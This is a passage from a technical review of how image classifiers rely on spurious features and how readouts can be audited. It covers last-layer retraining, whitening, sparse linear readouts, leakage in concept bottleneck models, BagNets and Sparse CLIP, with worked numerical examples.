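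A linear model with the lowest squared error on the training data computes

*r* = (*S*/(*C* + *S*))*x* + (*C*/(*C* + *S*))*z*,

so it gives more weight to whichever feature is less noisy. Suppose the network's representation is this single number. Retraining the readout can make *r* larger or smaller, but it can't separate *x* from *z*. The table shows the results when *x* has variance 1.

| | *C* = 0.1, *S* = 0.4 | *C* = 0.4, *S* = 0.1 |
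|---|---|---|
| Weight on the core feature | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Lowest possible error on new data | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Error after retraining the readout | 0.12 | 1.02 |
| Error from always predicting the average | 1.10 | 1.40 |

In the first column, retraining almost reaches the lowest possible error. In the second, enlarging *r* enough to use the core feature also enlarges the noise from *z*, so retraining recovers little. Ye and colleagues prove bounds with the same pattern for larger linear networks. When *C* is smaller than *S*, the error after long training approaches a limit of at most (1 + *C*/*S*) times the lowest possible error.

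They tested the idea on Waterbirds by flipping up to 10% of the bird labels while keeping the background mismatched with the label in 5% of images. They retrained readouts on an ImageNet network and on the same network after Waterbirds training. Waterbirds training raised worst-group accuracy by 1.8 points when no labels were flipped and lowered it by 5.5 points when 10% were. It already lowered accuracy at 6%, just after the birds became a less reliable guide to the label than the backgrounds. On their version of Dominoes, the effect of training ranged from a gain of 6.7 points to a loss of 12.

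Their remedy is to freeze some of the main directions of the pretrained representation and train the rest. With 10% of labels flipped, freezing a quarter of the representation gave 92.4% worst-group accuracy, compared with 87.6% for ordinary training. Using only the frozen directions gave 93.1%. Training on noisy labels had made useful bird information harder to recover. The groups here differ only in background, so these figures are not comparable with those from Kirichenko and colleagues.

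Noise alone can't explain Hermann and Lampinen's result, because probes had trouble finding their hard feature even though it was less noisy than the easy one. The model in *Freeze then Train* is linear, so it doesn't cover features that are hard to compute. In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) studied the effect of this difficulty by using the parity of different numbers of binary inputs as features, since parity is harder to learn when it depends on more inputs. They trained a network with 100 hidden neurons on an unlimited supply of new examples, in which the core feature always gave the right label.

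Simpler spurious features and stronger correlations generally delayed the learning of the core feature. But the network eventually learned the core feature perfectly, even with a correlation strength of 0.99. With limited data, slower learning led to worse final performance. Some suppressed features may therefore be ones the network would have learned with more data or longer training.

The network also divided its neurons into two groups, one for each feature. This would explain why retraining the readout often works, since a readout can reduce the weights on one group and keep those on the other. Qiu and colleagues found that retraining changed the weights in this way on several datasets. The neurons for the spurious feature remained after the network had fully learned the core feature, so a probe could find the spurious feature in a model that no longer relied on it much.

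### The images and scaling behind a new readout

Later work suggested that retraining the readout helps even on held-out images with the same correlation as the training set. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, tested this by varying the balance of the training and held-out sets, from minority groups 5% the size of the majority groups to groups of equal size. They kept the amount of data constant and gave the ordinary models the held-out images as extra training data.

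Retraining improved results significantly only when the held-out images were more balanced than the training images. A readout retrained at a given balance scored about the same as a whole network trained at the same balance. Hill and colleagues attribute one of the earlier successes on Waterbirds to its use of images from the validation set, where the groups are more balanced. So if retraining on unbalanced images fails to improve a model, that is poor evidence that the core feature is missing.

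A penalty on squared weights also favours directions in which the representation varies a lot, because the readout can use them with smaller weights. Suppose a background direction has a standard deviation of 3 and a bird direction has a standard deviation of 1. For a change of one standard deviation to move the score by one point, the readout needs a weight of 1/3 on the background or 1 on the bird. The squared weights are 1/9 and 1, so the penalty for using the background is a ninth as large. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann found that networks often give easy features a larger share of the variation, which would make a readout favour them even if they were no more useful.

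Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (*Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, 2026) remove this advantage by whitening the representation, which makes its directions uncorrelated and equal in variance. On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 points without background labels. Rescaling each entry separately instead lowered it, to 23.6 points below whitening. Whitening also improved deep feature reweighting on Waterbirds, but made no significant difference to it on CelebA.

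These comparisons used the same frozen network and training labels, so the difference in worst-group accuracy came from how the readout was fitted. Whitening does not always help, because a core feature can also vary a lot. On a text dataset where the spurious feature was the presence of words such as "never", whitening made no significant difference to an ordinary readout. Holstege and colleagues suggest that those words may not be a simple feature in this sense, and that the task may sometimes require them.

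### Making the readout sparse

An ImageNet readout on a ResNet-50 has 2,048 weights for each of 1,000 classes, too many for anyone to read. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, replace it with one that uses far fewer features. They choose the weights *w* with a method called the elastic net. For a numerical target *y*, it minimises

(1/2*n*) Σ*_i* (*y_i* − *k* − *w*·φ(*x_i*))² + λ[(1 − α)‖*w*‖²/2 + α Σ*_j* |*w_j*|],

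where φ(*x_i*) is the frozen representation of image *i*, *n* is the number of images and *k* is a constant. For classification, a logistic loss replaces the squared error. The part of the penalty with absolute values sets many weights to exactly zero, and the part with squares spreads weight among similar features. With two identical channels that both equal the label, λ = 0.1 and α = 0.5, each gets a weight of 0.46. The lasso, by contrast, could put all the weight on either one.

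The program starts with λ so large that every weight is zero, then lowers it in steps to produce a series of readouts from very sparse to dense. Wong and colleagues chose the sparsest readout whose accuracy on validation images was within 5% of the best. For ImageNet, about 20 features per class were enough for an accurate readout.

They also tested how well the ten most heavily weighted features per class summarise each readout, by keeping only those features or by removing them. Places-10 is a set of photographs of ten kinds of scene.

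| Features used | ImageNet, dense | ImageNet, sparse | Places-10, dense | Places-10, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 74.0% | 72.2% | 83.3% | 77.4% |
| Top ten per class | 58.5% | 69.8% | 83.6% | 77.4% |
| All except the top ten | 55.2% | 10.8% | 81.2% | 10.0% |

Making the readout sparse lowers accuracy by less than two points on ImageNet but by nearly six on Places-10. The top ten features account for almost all of the sparse readout's accuracy. The dense readouts are highly redundant. On Places-10, removing the ten largest weights for each class barely lowers the dense readout's accuracy, so a list of those features would be a poor guide to what its output depends on.

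### Can people predict and correct a linear readout?

Wong and colleagues then tested whether people could predict the model's choices. Participants saw pictures illustrating five features that the readout used for a class, along with each feature's weight, but not the name of the class. They chose which of three photographs best matched the features. The correct answer was the photograph to which the model gave the highest probability for that class. Across 1,000 tasks for each readout, participants were right 63.0% of the time with the sparse readout and 35.6% with the dense one, compared with 33.3% expected from guessing.

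The difference is large compared with the margins of error, which are about three points, but it doesn't show that people found the individual features easier to understand. The five features participants saw are about a quarter of what the sparse readout uses for a typical class, but only 0.2% of what the dense one uses. The dense readout could have done worse because participants saw so little of it. The sparse readout still helps an auditor, who can examine 20 features but not 2,048. Even so, participants using it chose the wrong photograph more than a third of the time.

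Predicting a model's output is also different from noticing its mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021), people used linear models to estimate apartment prices. Participants who saw the weights of a model with few features were better at predicting its output. But seeing the weights made people less able to notice and correct the model's large errors, possibly because they had too much information to process. Unnamed image features would probably take even more effort to interpret than the familiar apartment properties used in that study.

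### Checking the sparse model's findings on the original

Replacing a dense readout with a sparse one creates a new model, which may give different answers even if it uses the same frozen features and has similar accuracy. On ImageNet, the dense readout is wrong on 26.0% of images and the sparse one on 27.8%. If they never erred on the same image, they would disagree on about 54% of images. The real figure is probably much lower because the two readouts share features, but an auditor should measure it.

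Wong and colleagues also studied a language model that classified toxic comments, which its developers had trained not to treat mentions of identity groups as signs of toxicity. They fitted a sparse readout and found that words for these groups were prominent among the features that counted against toxicity. To confirm this, they added the word "christianity" to toxic comments. In their three examples, this lowered the toxicity score from 0.52 to 0.49, from 0.52 to 0.48 and from 0.51 to 0.45, and changed each label to non-toxic.

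The labels changed so easily in part because all three comments were already close to the 0.5 threshold. The sparse version had also classified all three correctly, so the test is evidence about that version. To check whether the original model behaves the same way, an auditor would need to add the word to the same comments and run them through the original readout, with an unrelated word as a control.

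The equivalent check for an image classifier is to edit the suspected feature in test photographs and compare how the labels from the sparse and original readouts change. If only the sparse readout's labels change, the original model may have other features that compensate. If both change, the original model also depends on the feature that the sparse readout helped the auditor find.

### Sparse readouts on newer encoders

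*DINO-QPM* (2026) applies a stricter form of sparsity to a frozen encoder from the DINO family. Each class gets the same fixed number of features, and every weight is either 0 or 1. The score for a class is therefore the sum of its assigned features, with no relative weights to interpret.

Such a simple readout can't reorganise the encoder's output, so *DINO-QPM* adds a learned mapping between the frozen encoder and the readout, which turns the encoder's representation into a new set of features. The readout is then very easy to read, but the mapping now contains some of what the model learns from the labels. For example, a readout with weights of 0 and 1 can't subtract a channel that records only lighting from one that records both plumage and lighting. If the model needs that correction, the mapping has to make it, and an auditor can't see it in the readout's weights. To find out which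 features this training added or strengthened, the auditor would have to compare probes on the mapping's output with probes on the frozen encoder.

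## Readouts over named or local features

A sparse readout gives an auditor fewer features to examine, but the auditor still has to find out what each one tracks. Some designers try to settle this during training, either by teaching each feature to match a named property or by restricting each feature to a small part of the image.

### From image to concepts to label

A concept bottleneck model scores an image on several named properties, called concepts, and then predicts the label from those scores alone. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) built such models to grade arthritis in knee X-rays using ten clinical signs, such as bone spurs, and to tell 200 bird species apart using 112 attributes, such as wing colour.

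They converted ordinary pretrained networks by resizing one layer to have one activation per concept. Let *g* be the part of the model that turns an image *x* into concept scores, and *f* the readout that turns the scores into a label *y*. They trained *g* and *f* in three ways.

- Independent training fits *g* to concept labels supplied by people, and fits *f* to those same true values.
- Sequential training fits *g* in the same way, freezes it, and then fits *f* to the scores that *g* produces.
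- Joint training fits both parts at once.

Joint training minimises

Σ*_i* [*L_y*(*f*(*g*(*x_i*)), *y_i*) + λ Σ*_j* *L_c*(*g_j*(*x_i*), *c_ij*)],

where *c_ij* is the true value of concept *j* for image *i*, *L_y* and *L_c* measure the errors on labels and concepts, and λ sets how much the concept errors count. The table gives errors on test images. The X-ray figures are root mean square errors, and the grades run from 0 to 3.

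| Training | X-ray grade | Bird species | X-ray concepts | Bird concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 0.529 | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 0.527 | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 0.543 | 3.1% |
| Standard network, with linear probes for the concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% | 0.680 | 9.3% |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on X-rays, but it raised the error on birds by 2.4 points with joint training and by more than six points with the other two methods. The concept scores were more accurate than probes on the standard network, so training on concept labels made the concepts easier to decode.

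These figures may overstate how well the network learned the bird concepts. The original attribute labels were noisy, so Koh and colleagues gave every training bird of a species the same attributes, chosen by majority vote. A network could then get "leg colour" right by recognising the species, even when the legs are hidden.

### Correcting a concept score

If a radiologist sees that what the model scored as a bone spur is an artefact, she can correct the bone spur score and run the readout again. Koh and colleagues simulated this by inserting the true concept values for the test X-rays. Replacing two of the ten concepts lowered the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. When they replaced all ten, the independent model had the lowest error, as expected, since its readout had learned from true values.

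Corrections can also increase a model's error. This happened, slightly, when Koh and colleagues inserted the true values into a joint X-ray model trained with λ = 0.01 instead of 1. Its readout had learned to use scores that no longer matched their names well. Corrections were harder to define for the bird models because the sequential and joint readouts used raw scores rather than probabilities, so the researchers set each corrected score to the 5th or 95th percentile of its values on the training images.

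Correcting a score intervenes on an activation, so it shows how the output depends on the score but not which property of the image produced the score. To see whether backgrounds mattered, Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own type of scene for training, then shuffled the scenes for testing. The standard network misclassified 62.7% of the test birds, and the bottleneck models misclassified 48% to 50%. Koh and colleagues attribute the improvement to species sharing concepts, so that the network sees each concept against several types of scene.

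That is a real gain, but the bottleneck models still failed on almost half the birds. Their readouts receive only the concept scores, so the new backgrounds could cause errors only by changing those scores. On these backgrounds, the models got about 7% of the concepts wrong, or eight per photograph, compared with about four in the ordinary test.

### How "has wings" can carry the background

Suppose one concept is "has wings", which is true of every bird. The model gives it an average score of 0.62 for birds on water and 0.58 for birds on land, perhaps because wings stand out better against water. Both scores round to 1, so the rounded concept can't help to separate waterbirds from landbirds. But a readout can compute

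*S* = 50(*ĉ* − 0.60),

where *ĉ* is the unrounded score. This gives +1 on water and −1 on land. A readout that outputs "waterbird" when *S* is positive would be right on 95% of the Waterbirds training images, and it would be relying entirely on the background. An auditor who read its weights would find a large weight on "has wings" and no mention of water.

Researchers call this leakage. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures it as

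*I*(*y*; *ĉ* | *c*) = *H*(*y* | *c*) − *H*(*y* | *ĉ*, *c*),

where *c* is the yes-or-no value of the concept and *H* is the remaining uncertainty about the label. If half the birds are waterbirds, and 95% of each type have the matching background, the uncertainty is 1 bit given only *c* and 0.29 bits given *ĉ* as well. The score for "has wings" therefore leaks 0.71 bits about the label.

Leakage also explains how a sensible correction can make the model's prediction wrong. If someone sees a wing score of 0.58 for a landbird that plainly has wings and raises it to 1, *S* jumps from −1 to 20, and the model confidently outputs "waterbird".

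### Leakage after joint and separate training

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) tested for leakage by training X-ray models with only one concept each. They compared each model with a predictor that received the concept's true value. The table gives the errors for two of the ten concepts and for the full set.

| Model | Concept 1 only | Concept 10 only | All ten concepts |
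|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| True concept values | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.16 |

The joint model predicted the grade almost as well with concept 10 alone as with all ten concepts, although the true value of concept 10 predicts the grade poorly. The model's score for that concept must have contained a lot of other information about the X-ray.

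Margeloiu and colleagues treat the sequential models as roughly equal to the true values and conclude that joint training causes the problem. But the sequential model had a lower error than the true value for nine of the ten concepts and tied on the other. Part of the difference could arise because a network's graded score smooths out noise in a radiologist's rating. Leakage is another possible explanation, and a cleaner experiment later in 2021 showed that separate training doesn't prevent leakage.

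Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, used images of handwritten digits with two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five". They removed every four and five from the data, so both concepts were false for every image. They trained a network to predict the concepts, froze it, and trained a second network to tell odd digits from even ones using the first network's two concept probabilities. The second network was 69% accurate, though it should have done no better than chance.

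The probability of "four" depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between fours and other digits, so it also indicates where the image lies among the other images. Mahinpei and colleagues found that this probability had a correlation of −0.72 with an image's position along the direction in which the images varied most. That position alone was enough to tell odd digits from even ones with 86% accuracy.

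Leakage gets worse when the list of concepts is incomplete. In an artificial task, the label was positive if at least two of three independent properties were true, but the model had concepts for only two of them. A model given only the true values of those two could score at most 0.875, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, because the third property decides the label whenever the first two disagree. The jointly trained model scored 0.999. Each of its two concept scores could predict the missing property with a score of about 0.75.

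### What the remedies achieve

The most direct remedy for leakage is to round each concept score to 0 or 1 before passing it to the readout. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on data whose concepts carried no information about the label. Accuracy was high with unrounded scores, which could only be due to leakage, and fell to about 0.5 when the scores were rounded.

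Rounding limits each concept to one bit, but many concepts together can still carry a lot of information. Ten yes-or-no concepts, for example, have 1,024 possible combinations. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless rounded concepts could capture more about the digit images than one might expect.

Adding a spare activation to absorb the missing property did not reliably work. Making the concept representations uncorrelated didn't work either, because two uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other.

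Even if the designer doesn't adopt rounding, an auditor can use it as a test by rounding the scores, refitting the readout and comparing the accuracy. A large drop in accuracy means the original readout used more than the named concepts, though some of the extra information may be legitimate, such as how severe a bone spur is.

Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, propose a stricter requirement: fixing the concepts should fix the output. If a model calls something an apple because it is small and round, changing the background should not change its answer. Every concept bottleneck model meets this requirement for its own concept scores, because the readout receives only those scores. With leakage, though, the output can change even when the object's actual properties stay the same. The background swaps described earlier test this directly, because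 they change the scene but not the bird.

Attribution maps give further reason to doubt that concept scores track the concepts they are named after. Margeloiu and colleagues found that maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird and maps for "leg colour" missed the legs. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) adds that different concepts often produced similar maps, so one plausible map can mislead. Such maps are weak evidence by themselves. The training labels may partly explain these results. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) points out that the bird labels described species rather than individual photographs, and argues for testing models on labels that mark only what is visible. Another useful test would be to recolour the legs in test photographs, which should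 change the score for "leg colour" but not the score for "wing pattern".

### Concepts that a language model supplies

Labelling thousands of images for every concept is expensive. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Das and colleagues, 2023) replaces the human labels with two existing models.

1. A language model lists visible properties of each class, such as "webbed feet" for a gull, and a program removes unsuitable ones.
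2. CLIP, which turns both images and text into lists of numbers, scores each training image by its similarity to each property's name.
3. A linear map learns to turn a frozen network's representation into scores that follow CLIP's.
4. A sparse readout predicts the label from these scores.

A simpler design feeds CLIP's similarity scores straight into the readout. In both designs, a concept's name is only as reliable as CLIP's scores for that concept. CLIP may give an image a high score for "webbed feet" because the image shows water, and there are no human labels to correct the error.

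In *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) found a more basic problem. Across eight datasets, large sets of properties from a language model performed about as well as random words.

A small calculation shows how this can happen. In the toy version of Waterbirds, the representation is (*b*, *g*), where *b* stands for the bird and *g* for the background. Suppose the word "umbrella" has the text vector (0.6, 0.8) and "Tuesday" has (0.8, −0.6). The image's similarity scores are

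*u* = 0.6*b* + 0.8*g*,

*t* = 0.8*b* − 0.6*g*.

A readout that computes 0.6*u* + 0.8*t* gets exactly *b*, so it identifies every bird correctly from "umbrella" and "Tuesday".

The same is true of larger models. Let *T* be the matrix whose rows are the words' vectors. If the image representation has 768 entries and the words' vectors span all 768 dimensions, then any readout *U* on the original representation equals *WT* for some weights *W* on the named scores. A readout over the named scores can therefore use anything that a readout over the original representation can, including backgrounds. Mahinpei and colleagues saw a related effect in their digit experiments, where meaningless concepts leaked more information as their number grew.

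A readout's high accuracy is not evidence that its feature names are right. An auditor can replace the names with the same number of random words, refit the readout with the same penalty, and see how much accuracy falls. If it hardly falls, the names explain little about how the model gets its answers. Each important name also needs the same tests as an unnamed direction, both on new images and with the named property edited.

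Short lists of attributes are more informative, because 32 scores can preserve at most 32 directions of the representation. Yan and colleagues searched for small sets and found 32 attributes that classified 200 bird species nearly as well as thousands from a language model. But their search selected attributes partly for accuracy, so it could have chosen some because their scores carry information that their names don't describe.

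Experts can also supply the names after training. *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models* (Mirhaji, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that explains a classifier's labels with rules written by experts. For a green metallic sweat bee, the rule includes a green head and thorax and no fuzzy body. The program combines the classifier's label with separate concept predictors, allows for their measured error rates, and picks the best-supported rule. The rule can teach a user how experts recognise the bee, but Mirhaji and colleagues state that it does not reconstruct the classifier's own decision process, so it isn't evidence that the classifier uses those properties.

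### Exact locations with BagNets

BagNets restrict where a feature can come from instead of giving it a name. Brendel and Bethge (2019) introduced them in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet*. A BagNet is a ResNet-50 with most of its larger filters replaced by single-position ones, so that each entry in the last grid of representations depends on only a small patch of the image. The same linear readout scores every patch, and the model averages the results:

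*S_c*(*x*) = (1/*N*) Σ*_p* *W_c*·φ(*p*),

where φ(*p*) is the representation of patch *p*, *W_c* holds the readout's weights for label *c*, and *N* is the number of patches.

Suppose a photograph of a gull has 100 patches. Twenty contain part of the bird and score 3 points each for "waterbird", while the other 80 show only water and score 1.5 points each. The average is (60 + 120)/100 = 1.8, and two-thirds of it comes from water. Covering the bird would not change the water patches' scores, but it could change the values that Grad-CAM assigns to the water in an ordinary ResNet-50.

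The location is exact only to within a patch, and neighbouring patches overlap. As with an attribution map, the auditor still has to find out which property of the water raises the score. Collecting the highest-scoring patches from many images can suggest an answer. For the tench, a large fish, Brendel and Bethge found that these patches often showed fingers against a greenish background, because many of the photographs show an angler holding up the fish.

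A BagNet using 33×33-pixel patches had the correct label among its top five guesses for 87.6% of ImageNet images, compared with 92.9% for the ResNet-50 that Geirhos and colleagues trained. A BagNet using 17×17 patches did about as well as AlexNet. These results showed that a model could classify most ImageNet photographs without using the arrangement of an object's parts.

### Training for features that people can understand

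Researchers have recently tried to make the features of large encoders easier to understand without relying on a fixed list of names. In *Sparse CLIP*, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) build sparsity into CLIP's training rather than adding it afterwards with a sparse autoencoder. CLIP learns to give an image and its caption similar representations, and mismatched pairs dissimilar ones. Sparse CLIP changes the last step by expanding the representation from 768 entries to 55,296 and replacing negative values with zero.

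Two lists without negative entries have a similarity of zero only if no entry is active in both. This pushes the model toward using different entries for unrelated content. Qin and colleagues trained two sparse versions and an ordinary one.

| | Ordinary training | Sparse | Sparser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries active | 100% | 0.66% | 0.47% |
| Accuracy on ImageNet | 78.0% | 77.1% | 77.0% |
| Average accuracy on six image collections | 75.1% | 75.6% | 75.1% |
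| Correct image found first for a caption | 45.5% | 43.7% | 41.8% |
| Clarity of features, on ImageNet | | 0.549 | 0.559 |

Clarity is the average similarity between images that activate the same feature, as measured by a separate CLIP model. The baseline for ImageNet is 0.485, and a published sparse autoencoder scored 0.519. That autoencoder belongs to a smaller CLIP model, so the comparison isn't entirely fair.

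Sparsity barely hurt classification but clearly made caption search worse. Qin and colleagues suspect that the sparse models concentrate on the main subject of a picture, while captions often mention several things. The wider last step adds 14% to the image encoder's parameter count, so the extra capacity may be masking some of the harm from sparsity. Barbiero and colleagues go further and call the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability an artefact of design, but they demonstrate this with language models rather than image classifiers.

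The evidence for Sparse CLIP's interpretability is weaker than the evidence for its accuracy. The clarity score resembles the monosemanticity scores that hardly separated trained autoencoders from random ones in tests by Klotz and colleagues. A more useful property of Sparse CLIP is that words activate the same features as images. Qin and colleagues ran 98,619 words through the model and named each feature after the words that activated it most. Many names, including "dog" and "British", matched the images that most activated the feature, though one feature responded to both dog roses and rose hips.

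Saved copies of the model from five stages of training let an auditor see when a feature appeared. One feature's name changed from "goatee" to "Ryan Gosling", then to "David Beckham". In a system that answers questions about pictures, suppressing the features most active for an object's name moved the answers away from that object. This suggests that the system uses those features, although suppressing equally active features for unrelated words would be a good control.

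Training can also encourage local features without restricting them as strictly as a BagNet does. DINOv3's training does this explicitly, which may be why people located its features more accurately than DINOv2's in the six-model study by Colin and colleagues. But the two models also differ in other ways, and DINOv3 still did worse than the supervised model of the same size.

In the September workshop paper *From Interpretability Methods to Interpretable Models*, Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026) argue that researchers should make such comparisons routinely. They say the field has focused on building and comparing methods, and has done little to study how interpretable the models are or whether newer ones are improving. They propose two lines of work. The first uses existing tools to compare what different models represent and compute. The second, which they consider harder and largely neglected,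 tests whether people who rely on a model can understand it. They say the participants should be independent evaluators rather than experts confirming what they already expect, and that this understanding "can only be measured, not inferred".

By that standard, a concept's name, a short list of weights and a Clarity score are all indirect evidence. In a direct test for Sparse CLIP, people would predict where each feature will be active in new photographs. The features would come from both Sparse CLIP and an autoencoder fitted to ordinary CLIP, and people would not be told which were which.
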